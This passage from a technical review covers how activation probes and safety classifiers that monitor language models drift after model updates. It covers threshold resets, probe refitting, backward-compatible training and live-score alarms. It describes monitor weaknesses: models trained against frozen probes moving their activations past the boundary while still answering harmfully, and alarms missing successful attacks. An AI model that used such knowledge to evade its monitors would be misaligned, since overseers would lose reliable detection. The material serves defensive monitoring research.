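Training on noise is then equivalent to adding a ridge penalty on large weights, and approximately so for logistic regression. The penalty helps the ranking, since Shire and Kim's largest loss of AUROC was smaller with a stronger penalty, but it didn't protect the threshold in most of their cells. Independent noise averages to zero over many texts, whereas a real update can shift all of them in the same direction.

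Using past updates is a better way to prepare a probe for future ones. The developer runs the labelled texts through several past versions of the model and trains one probe on all the activations. Any direction in which the versions differ then varies more in the training data, so the probe puts less weight on it.

For example, suppose a probe reads two independent features. On each, the class means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. The last update raised the first feature by 2 for every text, and the next one will do so again. The operator sets the threshold on the current version for a 1% false-positive rate:

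| | Trained on the current version | Trained on the current and previous versions |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weights on the two features | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| AUROC on any one version | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| False-positive rate after the next update | 18% | 8% |

The pooled probe has a slightly lower AUROC and cuts the false-alarm rate by more than half, although the rate is still eight times its target. It helps only if the next update resembles the last. Shire and Kim's study gives some reason to expect this, because nearly all its threshold failures were in the same direction. However, most of those failures followed a change from a base model to an instruct model, and an operator who already monitors an instruct model may never face another such change.

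Pooling can also extend across models. Bakker and Louizos describe ACT-ViT, a 2025 system that trains one shared network on labelled activations from several language models, with a separate linear adapter for each. Every new model still needs its own adapter, so pooling reduces the work after a model change but does not remove it.

### Training the new model to suit the old classifier

A model's developer can use representation regularisation across versions, which penalises a new version during training if it becomes incompatible with the old one. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) presents such a method for image search. It aims to make new vectors directly comparable with stored old ones, so that a company does not have to recompute the stored vectors.

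An embedding model of this kind has a classification head during training. In backward-compatible training, the developer also passes the new model's vectors through the old model's head, which stays frozen, and minimises

loss with the new head + λ × loss with the old head.

The second term is low only if the old head can still classify the new vectors, which is much the same as what an operator wants from a frozen probe.

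Shen and colleagues tested this on faces. They trained an old model on half the people in a collection of 1.7 million celebrity photographs and a new one on all of them. Verification decides whether two sets of images show the same person, here with one false match allowed per 10,000. Search looks for a person in a stored gallery, with a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Models that computed the two sets of vectors | Verification (%) | Search (%) |
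|---|---|---|
| Old and old | 77.9 | 59.3 |
| New, trained freely, and old | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New, with a penalty on squared distance from the old vectors, and old | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| New, backward-compatible, and old | 80.3 | 67.2 |
| New, backward-compatible, for both | 85.4 | 73.9 |
| New, trained freely, for both | 87.0 | 76.9 |

The last two rows show that compatibility lowered the new model's score by 1.6 points in verification and 3.0 in search. The method also failed in two variants, one that replaced an ordinary softmax loss with a margin-based one and another that forced the new vectors to have no negative entries. A third model, made compatible only with the second, could still work with the first model's vectors, though slightly less well than the second model had (54.0% against 56.3% in verification).

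The loss of accuracy can be larger on other data. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, trained an old model on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a new one on all of them. Backward-compatible training lowered the new model's own search accuracy from 68.1% to 62.4%.

Their alternative prepares the old model instead of changing how the new one is trained. When the old model embeds an image, a second network stores side-information, a short vector of features that the old task did not need. For instance, if the old task was to sort objects by colour, the old vectors may contain nothing about shape, which the side-information could supply. Once the new model exists, its developer trains a small network to predict the new vector from the old vector and the side-information.

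Searching the converted vectors with queries from the new model was 65.0% accurate, compared with 46.9% for backward-compatible training. Most of the gain came from the conversion, which reached 61.8% without side-information. Side-information mattered more over two updates in a row, where accuracy was 57.4% with it and 44.9% without it.

This method converts old vectors into new ones, but a frozen classifier needs new vectors converted into old ones. Ramanujan and colleagues state that only systems without trained weights, such as nearest-neighbour search, can avoid being updated themselves. An operator who has deleted the texts for privacy but kept labelled vectors with their side-information could still use the method to convert those vectors and train a new classifier on them.

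### A chain of maps

BC-Aligner, the method of Hu and colleagues, suits frozen classifiers better. The developer trains version k together with a matrix W_k that maps its vectors back to those of version k − 1, and minimises

loss on the main task + λ × average of ‖W_k z_k − z_(k−1)‖².

A classifier built on version 1 can then use vectors from version 4 in the form W₂W₃W₄z₄. The developer can delete the old models and keep only the matrices.

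Chained maps can amplify errors. Suppose W₂ triples the length of vectors in some direction. If W₃ makes an error of 0.1 in that direction, the classifier built on version 1 receives an error of 0.3. The full BC-Aligner loss therefore measures each new error as it passes through all the earlier maps and penalises it at every stage. Errors still accumulate, but if they are independent and not amplified, their combined length grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so four updates give twice the error of one.

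Hu and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, with five versions of a recommendation model trained on more and more data. In the meantime, five small classifiers stayed as they were when trained on the first version's vectors. One of them, for example, predicted whether a user would soon review anything. For musical instruments, the published percentages imply these averages:

| Method | Change in recommendation quality | AUROC of the frozen classifiers |
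|---|---|---|
| Keep every old model running | 0% | 0.687 |
| Keep only the first model | −26.8% | 0.687 |
| Train new versions freely, without a map | 0% | 0.505 |
| Train freely, then fit maps | 0% | 0.616 |
| Hold new vectors close to the old ones, without a map | −9.0% | 0.681 |
| BC-Aligner | −3.0% | 0.682 |

Without any alignment, the frozen classifiers performed at chance. Maps fitted afterwards recovered only about 60% of the lost accuracy, much less than Duan's maps did on fine-tuned language models. The task was harder here because the new versions were larger networks trained from scratch and the classifiers depended on a chain of up to four maps. Joint training recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. A learned map also let the vectors change with new data, which is probably why BC-Aligner reduced performance much less than keeping them fixed did. Results for video games and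 groceries were similar.

Language-model developers could add either kind of penalty to their fine-tuning. A learned map for whole activations is safer because it can protect classifiers that the developer has never seen. Training on a particular probe's loss rewards any change that keeps its scores right on the training texts, even if they go wrong elsewhere. It is hard to estimate from results on faces and shopping how much such a penalty would reduce a language model's performance. Duan's maps, ACT-ViT's adapters and Bakker and Louizos's anchors don't help with the estimate, since none of them changes how the language model itself is trained.

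### Who has to cooperate

| Method | What the classifier's owner does | What the model's developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors, or a probe built from activations | Stores some texts and runs them through each new version | Gives access to activations |
| Training on several versions | Trains the probe on past versions | Gives access to past versions as well |
| Backward-compatible training | Supplies the classifier, if it is to act as the old head | Changes the new model's training and accepts some loss of quality |
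| Forward-compatible training | Stores side-information and, in most cases, retrains | Trains the side-information network early and the conversion later |
| BC-Aligner | Applies the developer's maps | Trains a map with every version and publishes it |
| Text-only classifier | Runs a separate model | Nothing |

Someone who downloads another company's open model can use the first two methods without that company's help. They can also keep the old version on their own machines only to supply the probe's inputs, while the new version answers users. The old version must then process every conversation as well, and the probe monitors the text instead of the model that is answering.

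A customer who receives only text through a commercial service cannot use methods that need activations. They can stay on the old model for as long as the supplier offers it, but Hu and colleagues' second row shows how serious the disadvantages can become. The other option is a classifier that reads only text.

### Reading only the text

A text-only classifier computes its own representations, so replacing the guarded model doesn't change them. In Bakker and Louizos's study, Llama Guard 3 worked this way and labelled every model's answers without anchors or maps. Kramár and colleagues' comparison showed that using a text-only classifier doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The main drawbacks are that it needs extra computation and can't use anything the guarded model has computed but not yet written.

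That loss can be large. In Bakker and Louizos's quiz tests, a probe at the end of the question predicted which option the model was about to choose, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. A text-only classifier has only the question at that point. Internal activations may also carry extra information when the task is to predict from an unfinished solution whether a model will get a mathematics problem right.

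A text-only classifier that reads answers can still face drift after an update, because the new model writes different answers. If the new model also writes fewer harmful answers, the class proportions change. A classifier that reads only prompts avoids this problem, at least until users adapt to the new model. A supplier that runs the text-only classifier, as OpenAI does with its Moderation API, can also replace the model inside it.

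A text-only classifier can also provide the labels for training a probe. Bakker and Louizos trained their standard safety probes on Llama Guard's labels for 600 prompts per model, with no human labels. When tested on the model they were trained on, the probes predicted those labels with an AUROC of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat. After an update, an operator could label the new model's answers in the same way and train a new probe on them, though the probe would also learn the text-only classifier's mistakes.

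## When is a new threshold or a retrained classifier enough?

A new threshold is enough when a model update shifts a probe's scores but harmful prompts still score higher than benign ones. If the ranking has also got worse, refitting the probe on the new model's activations usually repairs it, provided the operator kept labelled texts and the labels still apply. Both fixes take little compute, but the operator first has to notice the problem, and an AUROC check misses nearly all threshold failures.

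### Checking the false-positive rate

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only the benign prompts that originally set the threshold T. The operator runs them through the new model and computes the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of their scores. With μ₀ and σ₀ for the old scores, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose T is −0.5, and an update raises the mean benign score from −4 to −3 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.6. T was 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean and is only 1.56 above the new one. The estimated rate therefore rises from 1.0% to 5.9%, and G is 6. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

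Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 Phase 1 cells, each a combination of update, dataset and layer. A cell counts as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate benign prompts rose or fell by at least a factor of two, as it did in about 103 cells.

| Check | What it compares before and after the update | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate (G) | Mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
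| Recount | Number of benign prompts that reach T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Whole distribution of benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule, from Duan's criteria | Ranking of labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule cleared every undamaged cell because it flagged only two cells in total.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the opposite weakness. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it also responds to changes that hardly affect the threshold. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. For bell-shaped scores, that shift raises the false-positive rate from 1% to only about 1.5%.

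False alarms matter more if most updates are harmless. If one update in ten caused damage and these rates held, half of the alarms from the estimated-rate check would be genuine, compared with 19% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Some of the "false" alarms would still be useful, because a 1.9-fold increase in the rate doesn't count as damage here.

Counting the benign prompts above T works about as well as the formula and doesn't assume bell-shaped scores, but it is subject to sampling error. At a 1% target, only ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach T before the update. If the true rate then doubles, the expected count is 20, with a standard error of about 4, so the operator could easily see 16 or 24. The formula uses all the scores instead of the top few, which helps with small samples. With 200 stored prompts, it distinguished damaged from undamaged cells better than counting did.

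The estimated-rate check also did well on the LoRA fine-tunes, where it flagged 95.9% of damaged cells and cleared 98.8% of undamaged ones. But when Shire and Kim removed test prompts that had appeared in one safety dataset's training conversations, the share of undamaged cells cleared on the safety fine-tunes fell to 78.4%, and they could not explain why.

Comparing the two models' activations directly is a poor substitute for either check. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how similarly two models represent the same texts, has a maximum of 1. It was at least 0.993 at every layer between the base models of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, yet false positives at the old threshold more than tripled.

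### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with many probes might want to know which to check first. Duan trained models to predict each probe's change in AUROC from information available before anyone tests the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, the size of its weights and the distance between the two classes.

Much of the pattern is simple enough for a lookup table, which predicts the average change seen in similar cases. Duan therefore compared the best trained predictor with the best of eight such tables, each time leaving one group out of the training data. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, with 1 for a perfect ordering:

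| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One language model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, ordering them by the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler orderings did. Duan recommends using the predictor to prioritise rechecks, not to replace measurement.

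An operator's own model will usually be absent from the predictor's training data, as in the third row, where the gain was smallest. The benchmark had only two models, so that row is also the least certain. The predictor also estimates changes in AUROC, so it would not detect a threshold failure that leaves the ranking intact.

Predicting which probes to check first may not save much work either. Running a text through the new model once produces the activations for every layer, so checking all the probes that use the same stored prompts takes little more work than checking one. Prediction is more useful when each check needs new labels or human review.

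### Monitoring scores on live traffic

A monitor on live traffic can catch changes that occur between updates. Leong built one that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. Leong used 50 benign streams to set the alarm level, so that about 3% of them would have triggered an alarm.

Leong tested four safety classifiers on 800 simulated streams, each with 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the alarm went off after about 40 shifted prompts on average. Every stream with a shift eventually set off the alarm, so the remaining runs failed because of false alarms.

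These shifts were easy to detect because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts benign. A classifier that correctly gives harmful prompts high scores will trigger the alarm even when the classifier is working properly. Successful attacks can also leave the scores normal. When Leong streamed 22 prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

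False alarms are also a practical problem. On benign streams of 500 prompts, the monitor's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. A service with a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so it would get 40 to 190 false alarms a day.

More varied traffic causes even more false alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. The test was still milder than real traffic, because Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

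After a model update, a change in live scores could come from the new model or from different traffic. Rescoring stored prompts helps separate these causes because the prompt texts stay the same. Stored prompts are therefore the better check for an update, and a live monitor is better suited to detecting input shift.

### Resetting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the operator scores the stored benign prompts with the new model and picks the lowest threshold that at most 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, this is usually the tenth-highest score. The probe's weights stay the same, and the operator needs no new labels.

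Shire and Kim tested this in all nine Phase 1 cells at the selected layer. Averaged over many random splits of the benign prompts, the false-positive rate returned to 0.98 to 1.02 times its target with stored prompts and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh ones. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, the rate was still within a factor of two of the target in all nine cells.

The reset controls false alarms only. Its effect on detection is clearest in the worst case, the update from Mistral 7B v0.1's base model to its instruct version:

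| | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old threshold | 1.0% | 39.6% |
| New model, old threshold | 15.1% | 79.1% |
| New model, new threshold | About 1% | 35.1% |

The reset removed the extra detection in the second row. The rate ended slightly below its original level because the ranking had also become a little worse. Mistral had a similar loss on the second dataset. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its original level or rose.

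Resetting the threshold should also help with the one update that failed open, Mistral 7B Instruct from v0.1 to v0.2, because the ranking barely changed. If the scores for both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a reset to 1% false positives would leave detection only about four points below its original level. Shire and Kim do not report a reset for that update.

A new threshold cannot recover detection lost because the classifier has become worse at ranking positive examples above negative ones. Duan measured the 10-point median loss of detection for harmfulness probes at a 1% false-positive rate on both models, so that loss would remain even after an ideal threshold reset. Across the same updates, including harmless quantisation, the median loss was 11.7 points for high-stakes probes, 6.7 for privacy probes and 3.3 for refusal probes. These figures are imprecise because each test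 set had at most about 150 negative examples, so one or two of those examples determined the threshold.

A reset can also hide weaker detection of a single category of harm. Shire and Kim altered copies of a model to weaken detection of one category, then checked 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category. Among the most strongly altered copies, the check found all eight cases in which detection of the category was still at least ten points lower after a reset. They designed the check after seeing how the altered models behaved, so it still needs an independent test.

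### Which benign prompts to use

The stored prompts must resemble the traffic the threshold will be applied to. Suppose the new threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate on stored prompts that are all ordinary questions, but 10% of real benign traffic is fiction about crime, and 10% of that fiction reaches the threshold. The overall false-positive rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, almost twice the 1% target. *The Base Case*, the anonymous submission mentioned earlier, found that resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the benign prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. Since the new threshold depends entirely on the stored prompts, the operator must also protect them from tampering.

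A threshold set on a small sample can miss its target false-positive rate even if the sample is representative. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the true rate after a reset has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. An operator who must stay below 1% can set the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores. This keeps the true rate below 1% with at least 95% probability, if the prompts are a random sample of benign traffic. The stricter threshold lowers the expected rate to 0.5%, but the guard also detects fewer harmful prompts. With 5,000 prompts, the operator could aim for an expected rate of about 0.75% with the same assurance.

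An operator without stored benign prompts could set the new threshold from unlabelled traffic instead. If 1.4% of traffic reached the old threshold before the update, the operator would set the new one at the score that 1.4% of traffic reaches after it. Shire and Kim found that this method returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update.

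This method detects a smaller share of attacks when attacks become more common. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the total, the extra ones filled most of the places above the threshold and pushed it up, so detection dropped to between 20% and 32%.

### Refitting the probe

To refit a probe, the operator runs the stored labelled texts through the new model and trains new probe weights on the resulting activations, using the old labels. The best layer and regularisation strength may have changed, so it makes sense to choose them again on held-out texts. The new probe's scores have a different scale, so the operator also has to set a new threshold. This requires benign prompts that the probe did not train on, because its scores on training prompts are too favourable.

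The computing cost is small. A pass through a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which agrees with the earlier figure of 8 billion for Gemma 3 4B. Assume 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each, an accelerator that completes 100 trillion useful operations a second, and a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Size of the new model | Operations | Accelerator time | Rental cost |
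|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5 minutes | $0.16 |
| 70 billion parameters | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 47 minutes | $1.56 |

Refitting a classifier takes little work because the operator can reuse the labels. For 10,000 texts, the activations of one layer with 4,096 dimensions take up 82 megabytes at 16 bits per number, and fitting a logistic regression to them adds little computation. Labelling the texts again at 30 seconds each would take a person 83 hours.

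Retraining a classifier is most worthwhile when an update has damaged its ranking of examples, as in Duan's fine-tuned models, where newly trained probes recovered nearly all the lost AUROC. After Shire and Kim's updates, retraining changed AUROC very little, so resetting the threshold would have been nearly as good.

Refitting on old texts has limits:

- If the operator has deleted the texts or their labels, refitting needs new labels, from reviewers or from a text-only classifier.
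- If the policy has changed, the operator first has to relabel at least the affected categories.
- If users have begun to send new kinds of input, refitting restores the old performance on old inputs but teaches the probe nothing about the new ones. As the jailbreak study by Piet and colleagues showed, the operator then needs labels for recent prompts.

### Refitting while the model is still training

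Some developers use a probe's score as a training signal, for example by penalising activations that the probe classifies as harmful. It is harder for a probe to stay accurate under this kind of training than under an ordinary update, because the training directly rewards activations that the probe misclassifies.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared fine-tuning models against frozen probes with fine-tuning them against continuously refitted ones. The models were a Llama model whose refusals had been removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. With frozen probes, the models' activations moved to the harmless side of the boundary, but the models still gave harmful answers. When the probes were trained a little further after every model update, harmful answers became much less common.

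Refitting needed no new labels, because it reused the same 750 harmful and 750 benign answers each time. A fresh probe on the finished model had an AUROC similar to that of a probe on the original model, so harmfulness was still linearly decodable even after training against probes for it.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had less consistent results with a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B. They tested frozen probes that had played no part in training the model and new probes fitted afterwards:

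| How the model was trained | AUROC of the frozen probes | AUROC of the new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, with a penalty from probes | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
| Preference tuning, answers ranked by a text classifier | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference tuning, answers ranked by one probe | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference tuning, answers ranked by ten probes | 0.994 | 0.992 |

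Training may have erased part of the signal in the third row, but that can't be the whole explanation. The old probes reached 0.866 on the new model, so a direction at least that good still existed, and fitting new probes didn't recover it.

A shortage of toxic examples is a likely cause. Wehner and Fritz fitted the new probes to the new model's own answers, and preference tuning had reduced the toxic share of those answers from 23% to 11%. If each new probe had 500 examples, like the original ones, only about 55 would have been toxic. Wehner and Fritz also report results from only a single run, which they describe as noisy.

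This could affect any probe that monitors answers, because a safer model produces fewer harmful examples to train the probe on. The 2026 study avoided the problem by running a fixed set of labelled answers through each new version of the model. An operator can do the same, although those answers may differ in style from what the new model writes.

### A procedure after an update

Duan recommends realigning a stale probe first and retraining it only if that fails. This order makes sense if labels are missing. If the operator has kept labelled texts, retraining needs about as many passes through the new model as realignment does, and it avoids the limit on how accurate a realigned probe can be.

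Duan also planned to recalibrate scores only if realignment failed. The results are no reason to delay a threshold reset until then, because Duan judged repairs by AUROC, which a reset cannot change.

The order below starts with the cheapest checks and repairs. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the operator does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before any update, store about 5,000 representative benign prompts and a few hundred labelled harmful ones from every category, all kept out of the probe's training data. | Inference from sampling error |
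| 2 | Before the new version serves users, run the stored prompts through it and count the benign ones that reach the old threshold. | Tested on public updates and LoRA fine-tunes |
| 3 | Compare AUROC and the detection rate in each category with their old values. | AUROC tested widely; the category check only on altered copies of one model |
| 4 | If the false-positive rate has moved but the ranking has held, reset the threshold. | Tested in nine cells, eight of them updates from a base model to its instruct version |
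| 5 | If the ranking has become worse, refit the probe on stored labelled texts and set a new threshold. | Refitting tested by AUROC; performance at a strict new threshold is inference |
| 6 | If there are no labelled training texts, realign the activations and then reset the threshold. | Realignment tested by AUROC; combining it with a reset is inference |
| 7 | If the policy or the traffic has changed as well, label recent prompts and add them before refitting. | New labels tested under input shift; combining them with a model update is inference |
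| 8 | Test the repaired probe on prompts that no earlier step used, and keep the old version in service until it passes. | Inference |
| 9 | After release, monitor live scores with an alarm calibrated on representative traffic. | Tested on simulated input shifts, not on model updates |
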